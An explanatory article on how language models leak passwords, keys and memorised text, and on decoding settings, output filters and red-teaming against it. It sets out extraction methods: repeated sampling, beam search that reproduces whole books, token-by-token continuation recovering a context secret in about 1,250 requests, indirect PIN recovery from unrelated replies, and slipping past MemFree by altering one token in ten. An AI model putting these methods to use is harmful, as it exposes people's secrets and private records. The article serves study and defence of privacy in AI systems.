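# Output filters, red-teaming and decoding controls against the disclosure of sensitive strings by language models

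## What are sensitive strings, and how does a language model come to emit them?

A sensitive string is a sequence of characters that does harm if it reaches the wrong reader. Examples are passwords, API keys (codes that a program uses to prove it may use a service), identity numbers, private addresses and protected passages of text. Many such strings appear in the web pages and books used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others appear in the instructions, emails and documents that companies and users give a model after training. The model can output any of these strings in a reply. Developers therefore restrict how the system picks its words, filter its replies, and pay people or build programs to attack it before outsiders do.

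### Tokens and the probability of a string

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as typical fragments. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The dog barked at the", for example, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). A separate procedure, called decoding, then picks one token and adds it to the text. These two steps repeat until decoding picks an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

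Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text on every run, apart from small hardware effects. Deployed systems often instead pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, which settings such as temperature adjust. After "Harry", such a system may produce "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

Since each token's probability depends on everything before it, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a string of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after a prompt $p$:

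$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid p) = P(y_1 \mid p)\times P(y_2 \mid p, y_1)\times\cdots\times P(y_n \mid p, y_1,\dots,y_{n-1})$$

The probability that a model emits a given string is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for a long string unless nearly all of them are close to 1. For example, a model with no information about a string of sixteen random digits, one token each, gives each digit a probability of about 0.1 and produces the full string about once in $10^{16}$ attempts. At 0.9 per digit, it produces the string almost one time in five, and at 0.99, about 85 per cent of the time. A model becomes likely to emit a secret when something in its weights or in the text it has been given raises these probabilities.

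### Secrets in the weights and secrets in the context

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the training text becomes more probable. Most of what the weights encode is general, but sometimes the model gives very high probability to each successive token of a particular training passage. Researchers call this memorisation. Given Lemley and Cooper's prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, continues with verbatim text from the first Harry Potter book under greedy decoding. Nobody can locate the passage in the weights as they could locate a file on a disk.

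Reproducing text from novels is harmless compared with disclosing sensitive data. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) credits Nicholas Carlini and colleagues with showing in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes recover unique items of training data, such as credit card numbers, from a language model. An item can be recoverable even if it appears in the training data only once.

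Extraction means getting a model to reproduce memorised text. In the standard set-up, as described in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), experimenters prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token sequence from its training data and check whether it produces the other 50. But a model can also reproduce text it hasn't memorised. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with a public training corpus, to repeat passages after them. It repeated 3,000 training passages and 3,000 passages from outside the corpus at equal rates, because it only had to copy the prompt. Short strings can also match because they are predictable. When the researchers had the base version of the model continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens, it reproduced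 text from outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as text from inside, so predictability accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions.

Their remedy is to measure how probable the model makes comparable text that it cannot have seen, and to claim memorisation only where a training sequence's probability exceeds that baseline. For Llama 3.1 70B on books, with 50-token continuations, the baseline was between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage can exceed such a low baseline and still never appear in any number of samples that an attacker could feasibly draw, so a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract by sampling.

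The baseline for a secret is easy to calculate when the string is random. Sixteen random digits have a baseline of $10^{-16}$, so a model that emits the right sixteen has almost certainly memorised them or has them in its context. A four-digit PIN has a baseline of one in 10,000, so a correct PIN is very little evidence of either.

The context is the text that the model receives along with a request. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any stored notes about the user, documents that a search has fetched, and the conversation so far. A model can disclose a secret in its context without having been trained on it, because capable models are very good at copying from the context, as the repetition test showed. A common case appears in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that catalogues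 software weaknesses. An operator writes the credentials for a tool into the system prompt, and an attacker who obtains the prompt can then use them elsewhere. OWASP advises keeping such data out of the system prompt, in systems that the model does not directly access.

It can be hard to tell from a reply alone where a string came from. In May 2026, amid press reports that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers, with training data as the presumed source, a Gizmodo journalist asked several chatbots for his own. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a number and an address that had once been correct, while Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini declined to give the phone number. ChatGPT had apparently taken both from a PDF of a public-records request he filed in 2016. If so, the strings came from a retrieved document, and removing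 them from the model's weights would not have prevented the disclosure.

### Three quantities called entropy

How much a safeguard can do depends heavily on how hard the secret is to guess. Secret entropy is the attacker's uncertainty about the secret, measured in bits. With $N$ equally likely candidates, it equals $\log_2 N$, so each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed to try them all. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 candidates, or about 13.3 bits of entropy, while a random 128-bit key has 128 bits. At a million guesses a second, a program could try every PIN in a hundredth of a second but would need about $10^{25}$ years to try every key.

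A secret's length can overstate how hard it is to guess. If the attacker knows that the owner used a birthday as the PIN, at most 366 candidates remain and the entropy drops to about 8.5 bits, though the PIN still has four digits. Secret entropy measures a particular attacker's uncertainty about the secret, so it falls as that attacker learns more.

Entropy has two other meanings in this field, and confusing them leads to bad conclusions. *Next-token entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lemley and Cooper compare memorisation to a loaded die that lands on one face 95 per cent of the time. If the other five faces share the remainder equally, a roll has about 0.4 bits of entropy, compared with 2.6 for a fair die. *Character entropy* measures how evenly a string uses its characters. Programs that search for leaked credentials use it to find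 text that looks machine-generated.

If a model has memorised a random 128-bit key, the key has 128 bits of secret entropy for an outsider who has never seen it, but the model's next-token entropy is close to zero at each step once it has begun to write the key. The key's character entropy is high. A randomly drawn PIN that happens to be 7777 has a character entropy of zero but 13.3 bits of secret entropy. A checksum printed on a public web page looks as random as any key but is not secret.

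*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) measures two of these quantities separately. The researchers hid random digits in a model's context and tracked the attacker's remaining uncertainty about them, which starts at about 3.32 bits per digit and reaches zero on full recovery. They also reported, under a different name, how varied the model's emitted digits were, which can be computed without an attacker or a secret.

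### Emission and disclosure

Emission means that the string appears in the output, while disclosure means that the reader learns something new about the secret. People often treat the two as the same, which is usually harmless because a model that prints a password in answer to a question about it has done both.

If a language model counts from 0000 to 9999, it emits every four-digit PIN, including the user's, without disclosing any of them. A reader trying to guess the user's PIN has the same 10,000 equally likely candidates after the reply as before it.

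A release can disclose information about a secret without emitting the secret itself. Kaplan and colleagues use a secret made of random bits, arranged in pairs, and a release that shows only whether the two bits in each pair match. This gives nobody better than even odds of guessing any single bit, but it reduces the possibilities for each pair from four to two, so a 128-bit key keeps only 64 bits of its entropy.

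How much such a release helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already knows. An attacker with no other information must still guess the 64 remaining bits, which is a serious obstacle. An attacker who already has a list of 10,000 candidate keys that includes the true one can check each candidate against the release. A wrong key passes with probability $2^{-64}$, so in all likelihood only the true one remains. Kaplan and colleagues argue that one cannot say whether the release or the list disclosed the key without specifying what the attacker knew beforehand, and their formal definition of a safe release includes that prior knowledge.

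Language models also leak in this indirect way. Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models, which refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. Yet a decoder trained on ordinary replies recovered the exact four-digit secret from one of them 82 per cent of the time. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) could tell which PIN a system prompt held from the model's lists of random integers, even after removing exact matches.

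A small disclosure matters far more for some secrets than for others. Suppose a reply discloses 6.6 bits, enough to rule out 99 of every 100 candidates. That leaves only 100 possibilities for a four-digit PIN, few enough to try by hand, but a 128-bit key still has more than 121 bits left, so the attacker is practically no closer to finding it.

### The path of a request through a deployed system

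Some protections act on the weights before anyone sends a request. OpenAI filters its models' training data to reduce personal information. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, and differentially private training adds noise so that no single example can shift the weights much. Unlearning alters the finished weights to erase a memorised passage. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) applies it to sensitive text in models of computer code. None of these methods protects a password that arrives in the context, so the safeguards added after training have to cover that password as well as whatever remains in the weights.

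A shop might put a database password in its support assistant's system prompt, against OWASP's advice, and a visitor might ask the assistant for it. A program called an input check first screens the request and may reject or flag it. If the request passes, the operator's software combines it with the system prompt, any stored notes and any retrieved documents, and sends the whole text to the model.

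The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, which makes the opening words of a refusal likely and the first characters of the password unlikely. Once the model has produced the first few characters, the later ones may still be likely, because the model can continue copying from its context. OWASP warns that training a model not to reveal its system prompt does not guarantee that it will always comply. Decoding turns the resulting probabilities into text, and sampling sometimes produces an unlikely opening.

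The reply then goes to an output filter, which passes, redacts or blocks it before the visitor sees it. An exact-match filter compares the reply with a fixed list of strings, while a classifier filter uses a trained model to recognise kinds of strings, such as card numbers, without a list of the strings themselves. OWASP prefers independent checks like these to instructions in the system prompt. Finally, the system logs the exchange, so that an operator who finds a leaked password in the log can change it.

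Lemley and Cooper point out that users of a hosted product may never receive text that the model has memorised. People who download a model's weights have no such barrier, because they choose their own decoding method and need not run any filter.

Red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on its developer's behalf to find failures early, can target the model alone or the complete product. OpenAI ran safety evaluations of GPT-5.6 without the system-level safeguards to judge the model's underlying behaviour; testing the complete product would better measure what a visitor could actually obtain. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external testing for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's trained refusals), repairs, fresh rounds with automated attackers, and reruns of jailbreaks from earlier periods to check that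 they no longer work. OpenAI was mainly concerned there with misuse, such as cyberattacks, but a team looking for leaks of secrets can work the same way, often by planting a canary, an invented secret that the testers will recognise if it appears in the output. The hardest test comes from an adaptive attacker, who, like a real thief, changes each attempt in response to the last reply.

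## Do temperature and other sampling settings stop a memorised string from coming out?

Sampling settings can make a memorised string less likely to appear in a reply, but rarely by enough to stop someone who can keep asking. Developers adopted these settings to add some randomness, because greedy decoding tends to produce monotonous text. The settings therefore act on every token in the same way, whether or not it is part of a sensitive string.

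### Greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, $y(v)$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. In these terms, greedy decoding is

$$z_t=\arg\max_{v}\, y(v)$$

Temperature sampling divides each score by a positive number $T$, turns the results into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P_T(v)=\frac{e^{y(v)/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{y(u)/T}}$$

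Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each of the model's token probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. Setting $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature flattens them, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and discards the rest. If $K$ is the set of tokens kept,

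$$P_K(v)=\frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u\in K}P(u)}\ \text{ for } v\in K,\qquad P_K(v)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Nucleus sampling uses the same formula, but the set changes size at each step. The set is the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $q$. Most software calls this threshold top-p, but $p$ stands for something else below.

If a model gives every correct token of a memorised continuation a probability of 0.95, greedy decoding emits the string every time. Top-k sampling with $k=40$ keeps each correct token and may raise its probability slightly, because the discarded tokens' share goes to those that remain. Nucleus sampling with $q=0.9$ also emits the string every time, because the correct token exceeds the threshold by itself and is the only one kept. A temperature above 1, however, makes the string less likely.

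### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Ten such tokens have a joint probability of $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. Suppose that one rival token holds the remaining 0.05 at each step. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces both probabilities with their square roots and rescales them:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.95}}{\sqrt{0.95}+\sqrt{0.05}}\approx 0.81$$

The probability of the whole string falls to about 0.13. But an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Requiring this to be at least 0.9 and solving for $n$ gives

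$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log 0.1}{\log(1-p)}$$

| Setting | Each correct token | Ten-token string | Queries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, or nucleus with $q=0.9$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 17 |

Doubling the temperature cuts the risk from a single reply by almost four fifths, yet it costs a persistent attacker only 14 more requests.

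Raising the temperature is more effective when each token has more alternatives, because it shifts probability to every unlikely token. Suppose the string consists of digits, one token each, and each correct digit has probability 0.95, with the nine wrong digits sharing the remaining 0.05 equally. At temperature 2, the probability of each correct digit falls to about 0.59. A four-digit PIN still comes out in 12 per cent of replies, over a thousand times as often as a blind guess would be right. It also appears about thirteen times as often as the most common wrong PINs, so an attacker could identify it by counting. A sixteen-digit number comes out only about once in 4,400 replies, and an attacker would need about 10,000 queries for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. Raising the temperature therefore protects long strings better than short ones, though 10,000 queries is still very few compared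 with the $10^{16}$ numbers that an attacker without the model would have to consider.

### Why one greedy test misses memorised text

Researchers have usually measured extraction with a single greedy attempt per training passage, a test they call discoverable extraction. They favoured greedy decoding on the grounds that sampling favours novelty and so makes a match with existing text less likely. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that one greedy attempt can miss text that repeated sampling recovers.

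One example is an encyclopedia entry on a Japanese handball player. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 12B, an open model with a public training corpus, placed him at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games given in the training text, so it did not reproduce the entry exactly. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the entry exactly about 9 per cent of the time. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable string. If even one token in a memorised passage is only the second most probable at its position, greedy decoding will never produce the passage from that prompt.

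Their replacement takes the number of attempts into account. A training passage is *(n, p)-discoverably extractable* if $n$ independent samples, each starting from the passage's opening, contain the exact continuation at least once with probability $p$ or more. Writing $p_z$ for the chance of success on one attempt, the condition is

$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ \ge\ p$$

The greedy test is the special case $n=p=1$. To apply the new measure without drawing $n$ samples, the experimenter feeds the true passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each correct token, adjusts it for the sampling settings and multiplies the adjusted probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results agreed. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same measure.

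Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of 10,000 passages from Pythia 2.8B, all taken from a collection of Enron emails in the training data. Top-40 sampling at temperature 1 extracted 9.04 per cent with enough attempts. For Pythia 12B the rates were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent, so greedy decoding missed more passages in the larger model. Testing with greedy decoding alone could also rank models wrongly, since Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

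The greedy rate overstates the danger from an attacker with few attempts, though. To match the number of passages that greedy decoding extracted from Pythia 2.8B, an attacker would have to sample more than 17 times per passage if an even chance of each appearing is enough, and more than 169 times if each must be almost certain to appear. A cap on requests can therefore keep extraction low, and the researchers suggest rate limits. The limit has to suit the secret, because an attacker who can check a card number elsewhere needs it to appear only once.

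With one attempt and a required probability of 0.1, sampling from the top two tokens extracted about 1.5 per cent of passages, while sampling from the top 40 or 80 extracted less than greedy decoding did. As the number of attempts grew, sampling from the top 40 or 80 overtook sampling from the top two. Larger nuclei and higher temperatures followed a similar pattern. Widening the choice lowers the probability of a correct token that was already a candidate, but it also admits correct tokens that a narrower choice would exclude or almost never draw. The settings that best protect against a single query can therefore help an attacker who queries the model thousands of times.

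Truncation can make some strings impossible to generate from a given prompt. Under top-40 sampling, about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron continuations had a probability of exactly zero because at least one correct token ranked below the top 40. But a different prompt or a larger $k$ could make the same string possible, and truncation mostly excludes text that the model was already unlikely to emit. Strongly memorised strings can still come out because all their tokens rank near the top.

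To rule out lucky matches, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on emails the model had never seen. After 500,000 queries at a required probability of 0.9, the rate was 0.3 per cent for unseen emails and 4.4 per cent for training emails. Tiwari and Suh (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*. In Llama and OPT models, the usual extraction rate understated leakage under randomised decoding by a factor of up to 2.14. They also found that partial leaks were no easier to obtain than verbatim ones under top-k and nucleus sampling.

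### Nucleus sampling on duplicated text

A wider nucleus can interrupt a memorised passage only where the model gives another token a substantial probability. How often that happens depends on how strongly the model has memorised the passage, which increases with repetition in the training data. Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization* by controlling the number of copies in the training data.

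The researchers took about 500,000 web documents and duplicated some of them, so that 280 documents appeared twice, another 280 three times, and so on up to 30 times. They then trained two small existing models, GPT-Neo 125M and 350M, for one pass on the collection. They prompted each model with the openings of the duplicated documents, sampled continuations at nucleus thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, and counted how many matched the original text exactly.

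Raising the nucleus-sampling threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced exact reproduction, but proportionally least for the text that the models had memorised best. The smaller model's reproduction rate fell from 10 to 4 per cent for documents with 15 copies, from 69 to 37 per cent for those with 20, and from 97 to 78 per cent for those with 25. The larger model still reproduced 84 per cent of the 25-copy documents at the widest setting, against 93 per cent at the narrowest.

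Borec and colleagues attribute this to peaked distributions. Once the memorised token's probability exceeds the threshold, the nucleus contains only that token, so sampling always selects it. The experiment did not test thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, which earlier work on text quality had recommended. Larger models might also behave differently. A higher threshold would include more alternative tokens, but even with no threshold, sampling follows the model's own probabilities, under which the ten-token string above still comes out 60 per cent of the time.

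Even when the models did not reproduce a document exactly, they often came close, which the researchers call "soft" memorisation. They scored inexact continuations with BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 1. Documents with 30 copies scored 0.84 in the smaller model at the narrowest setting and 0.71 at the widest, while documents that appeared once scored 0.02 or less. A near-copy of a protected passage can do much the same harm as an exact one. A near-copy of a key won't work, but it may make the real key easy to guess. If an attacker knows that one of a key's 32 hexadecimal characters is wrong, there are only 480 possible corrections, which reduces the uncertainty from 128 bits to fewer than nine.

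### Whole books from open-weight models

Larger models have memorised some texts much more thoroughly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the probabilistic measure to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book in small steps and computed the probability of each 50-token continuation under top-40 sampling at temperature 1. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is demanding because even a passage whose 50 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 comes out only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

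Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of at least one in two to passages covering 43 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, and at least one in a hundred to passages covering 91 per cent. For Pythia 12B, passages with a probability of at least one in a hundred covered 0.4 per cent of the book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from the large training collection that included these books, so a low average across a collection does not mean that a particular string is unlikely to come out.

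The researchers then replaced sampling with beam search, a deterministic procedure that keeps several partial continuations at once, eight in this case, and extends the most probable ones. They gave the model the first few words of Harry Potter and supplied the next chapter heading whenever it stopped generating. The model produced nearly the whole book, and its output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

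In July 2026 *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* measured the gap between what a model has memorised and what sampling can bring out. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages almost certain to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3 per cent, or 18.7 per cent if small differences were allowed. They propose calling a passage extractable only if it would almost certainly come out within a stated, realistic sampling budget.

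By that definition, a sampling setting can make a passage non-extractable for a particular attacker even though it stays in the weights. But the definition also covers other decoding procedures that use similar compute. One is the constrained beam search from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, which can extract low-probability passages with about as much compute as 20 samples.

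### Diffusion models and the number of steps

Diffusion language models generate text by starting with a row of masked positions and filling them in over several steps, often many at a time. The number of steps is also a decoding setting, and developers usually choose it by weighing speed against quality.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, proved that splitting the same filling order into finer steps cannot lower the probability of exact recovery, provided that correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover. For example, suppose a model has memorised two equally likely two-token strings that differ in both positions. If it draws both tokens at once, it chooses each independently and produces a given string a quarter of the time. If it draws them one after the other, the first token determines the second, and it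 produces that string half the time.

In one study, researchers trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and then on Enron emails. They tested 3,000 prompts that led up to an email address and counted the addresses with at least an even chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model. For the diffusion model, it was zero when the model filled every position in one step and 16 when it filled them one at a time. The same change raised the count from 9 to 179 for LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model with far more training. Its count for phone numbers rose from 7 to 23.

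Fast generation suppresses exact copying in diffusion language models, but it also lowers output quality. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) likewise reports that the settings that favour accuracy expose the most training data, and that a higher temperature reduces extraction only slightly.

### High uncertainty can come just before a memorised passage

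Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, found evidence that a model is not safest when it is most uncertain about the next token, even though next-token entropy is low once the model is reproducing memorised text. They studied cases in which Llama 2 70B stopped following a repetitive instruction and produced other text. When that text was memorised training data, a run of several high-entropy tokens came just before it. Other departures from the instruction usually lacked such a long, strong spike in entropy.

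With one attack method, the model's uncertainty about the next token averaged 7.21 bits over the five tokens before each memorised passage, compared with 3.81 bits over the first five tokens of replies that contained no such passage. These averages are equivalent to choosing among about 148 and 14 equally likely tokens. With another method the averages were 6.64 and 6.10 bits, a much smaller gap. The comparison is imperfect because it sets the middle of some replies against the beginning of others.

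The researchers then optimised inputs to keep the model uncertain. On Llama 2 70B, 22.2 per cent of replies to these inputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, compared with 10.8 per cent of replies to random inputs. They used greedy decoding for the optimised inputs, so the uncertainty came from the model's probabilities, not from random sampling.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent if uncertainty affects where a memorised passage starts and peaked probabilities keep it going. When no continuation is clearly favoured, the model may happen to pick a token that starts a memorised passage, and each correct token then makes the next one more likely. Ko and colleagues suggest that high entropy is necessary for a leak, but do not claim that it is sufficient. It can be necessary only when the attacker does not know how the text begins, because in the book experiments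 the prompt already contained the preceding words and the correct continuation was highly probable from its first token. Ko and colleagues also did not test whether raising the temperature produces more leaks. Their result does mean that a monitor cannot treat high next-token entropy as a sign that memorised text is not about to appear.

### What the settings cost, and who controls them

In a hosted product with fixed settings and a limit on requests, a higher temperature makes accidental disclosure rarer and deliberate extraction slower. This benefit shrinks as more people use the product. If a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a stranger's phone number and a million people each use it once, the number will appear about a thousand times.

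Raising the temperature also makes correct output, such as a date or a line of working code, less likely. At temperature 2, the chance of producing a correct ten-token answer with the probabilities in the table also falls from 60 to 13 per cent. Unlike a rule that blocks copied n-grams (runs of consecutive tokens), a sampling setting involves no comparison with the training text, so it cannot suppress a memorised secret without affecting correct answers. Developers can restore quality by discarding unlikely tokens after raising the temperature, but this can also restore the secret. At temperature 2 the memorised token still has a probability of 0.81, so a nucleus threshold of 0.8 leaves it as the only choice and the string comes out every time.

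Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the sampling settings or replace sampling with beam search. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* notes that an attacker with the weights of a diffusion model can tune decoding to extract as much training data as possible. Hayes and colleagues point out that people who use a hosted model through an API can often choose the sampling scheme too. Those users can set the temperature to zero even if the developer chose a different default.

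Fixing the temperature on the server closes that route, but it does not change the ranking of tokens. For a 50-token string with the probabilities above, an attacker sampling at temperature 2 would need about 70,000 full attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. If the service lets users supply the beginning of the text to be continued, the attacker can instead sample each next token 25 times, add the most frequent one to the text and repeat. This takes 1,250 short requests and has about a 99 per cent chance of recovering the whole string. The same arithmetic applies to a password in the model's context, where copying can make each correct token just as probable. Many chat products do not let users continue a reply in this way, but Luo and colleagues note that researchers have extracted long book passages from commercial systems as well.

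## Can a model be stopped from copying its training text word for word?

A developer who has the training text can stop a model from reproducing word for word any passage longer than a chosen length. But the model can still produce the passage with a few tokens changed, and many secrets are too short for this rule to block. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter and showed how much it let through.

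### Rejecting a copy, or choosing another token

The simplest method is to compare the model's finished response with the training text and, if they match, discard it and generate another. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. It works badly on strongly memorised text. If a model produces a memorised passage 95 per cent of the time, the system needs 20 attempts on average to get anything else, and it never will under greedy decoding, which repeats the same output each time. A check that only matches whole responses also misses a response that starts with copied text and then departs from it.

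Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks each token before adding it to the response. It works with n-grams, and the researchers chose runs of ten tokens:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program takes the highest-scoring token and joins it to the last nine tokens of the text so far, including the prompt.
3. It looks up this ten-token run in an index of the training text.
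4. If the run is there, the program rules the token out and returns to step 2 with the next-best token.
5. Otherwise it adds the token to the response, and the model scores the next position.

The same rule works with random sampling. If $x_1,\dots,x_i$ is the text so far and $D_n$ is the set of n-grams in the index, the new probability of token $t$ is

$$P'(t)=\frac{P(t)\,\mathbf{1}[(x_{i-n+2},\dots,x_i,t)\notin D_n]}{\sum_u P(u)\,\mathbf{1}[(x_{i-n+2},\dots,x_i,u)\notin D_n]}$$

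where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the run is absent from the index and 0 if it is present. With top-k sampling, the program removes the forbidden tokens first and then keeps the $k$ best of the rest. Each candidate needs only one lookup, because earlier steps have already checked every run that ends earlier in the response.

### How a Bloom filter makes the lookup cheap

The researchers used the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 GB of text, which is too much to search at every token. They therefore stored its n-grams in a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items were added without keeping the items themselves.

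A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially set to 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through $k$ hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it computes the positions in the same way and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the n-gram was never added. If all are 1, the n-gram is probably in the filter, though other entries may have set those bits. A Bloom filter can therefore produce false positives but not false negatives.

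The designer chooses how often that happens. For $N$ entries and a false-positive rate $f$, the filter needs

$$m=\frac{-N\ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}\ \text{ bits},\qquad k=\frac{m}{N}\ln 2\ \text{ hash functions}$$

At the 1 per cent false-positive rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry and seven hash functions, however long the n-grams are. Cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent would make the filter 50 per cent larger. A false positive does little harm in ordinary prose, where the model uses its next most likely word instead, but it can corrupt a date or a line of code.

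The filter stored only repeated 10-grams and took up 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion entries at 9.6 bits each. Storing all 10-grams would have taken 40.5 GB, enough for about 34 billion entries. Ten thousand lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

### Choosing the length, and leaving out rare text

If $n$ is too small, the filter blocks ordinary language. Even at ten tokens it blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." To estimate how often the filter would block legitimate output, Ippolito and colleagues ran it on the reference answers of standard benchmarks. For most tasks, it blocked little more than 1 per cent of the 10-grams, about the rate expected from false positives alone. But 89 per cent of the reference summaries in a collection of US bills contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often the name of a statute. In one Russian task, the filter blocked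 43 per cent of all 10-grams, because the model's mainly English vocabulary splits Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens cover only a short phrase.

If $n$ is too large, more copying gets through. A filter with $n=50$ permits 49 copied tokens in a row. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) tried values of $n$ from 3 to 10 on models with 70 billion or more parameters. They measured how much each method reduced the gap in copying between a large model and a smaller one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. MemFree removed at least 75 per cent of the gap for only one of six pairs of models. For that pair, search results supported 37 per cent of the claims in MemFree's generated biographies, compared with 53 per cent for the researchers' own method, which also has a mathematical bound. Their version of MemFree blocked n-grams from only one retrieved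 passage per prompt, so a filter over the full training set might have prevented more copying.

The other way to keep the filter small is to leave out rare text. In the main experiments, the filter held only 10-grams that appeared at least ten times in the Pile, on the grounds that models mostly memorise repeated text. Without MemFree, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of 30,000 test passages exactly, compared with four when MemFree was used. All four appeared fewer than ten times, so the filter did not contain them.

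That is an excellent result for licences and famous speeches, but a password or API key may appear in the training data only once. The model is less likely to memorise a string it has seen once, but if it does, this filter cannot stop the model from repeating it. The 40.5 GB version would include the key, and a large operator could easily provide the memory, but it would also block every ten-token run that occurs anywhere in the Pile, including harmless ones.

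### What MemFree left in the output

Ippolito and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on 30,000 passages, 1,000 at each of 30 levels of repetition. They ran the usual extraction test, giving each model a 50-token prompt and generating the next 50 tokens with greedy decoding. They then compared each continuation with the original using BLEU, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1.

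Larger models produced closer matches without the filter, but with it average BLEU stayed near 0.6 at every model size. That score still means a great deal of shared wording. The filter helped most with the most repeated passages. Most continuations satisfied the rule with fewer than five of their 50 tokens changed, and some were still obvious copies, many of them lists of numbers. In 0.16 per cent of cases, the filter raised the output's BLEU score against the original by more than 0.1.

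An invented medical record shows why so few changes are enough. Treat each word as one token:

*Maria Ortega of 12 Mill Road visited the clinic and learned that her biopsy had found a small malignant tumour*

The sentence has 20 tokens. If the model starts to reproduce it, the first nine tokens pass. The tenth, "and", would complete a forbidden run, so the program rules it out and the model might write "&" instead. Every run that includes the "&" now differs from the training text, so the next nine tokens pass as well. The twentieth, "tumour", would complete another forbidden run, and the model might write "tumor":

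*Maria Ortega of 12 Mill Road visited the clinic & learned that her biopsy had found a small malignant tumor*

The response contains no ten-token run from the original, but it discloses the patient's name, address and diagnosis. In general, changing one token in every $n$ can satisfy MemFree, which leaves $(n-1)/n$ of the text intact. Even with $n=3$, two thirds of the tokens can remain.

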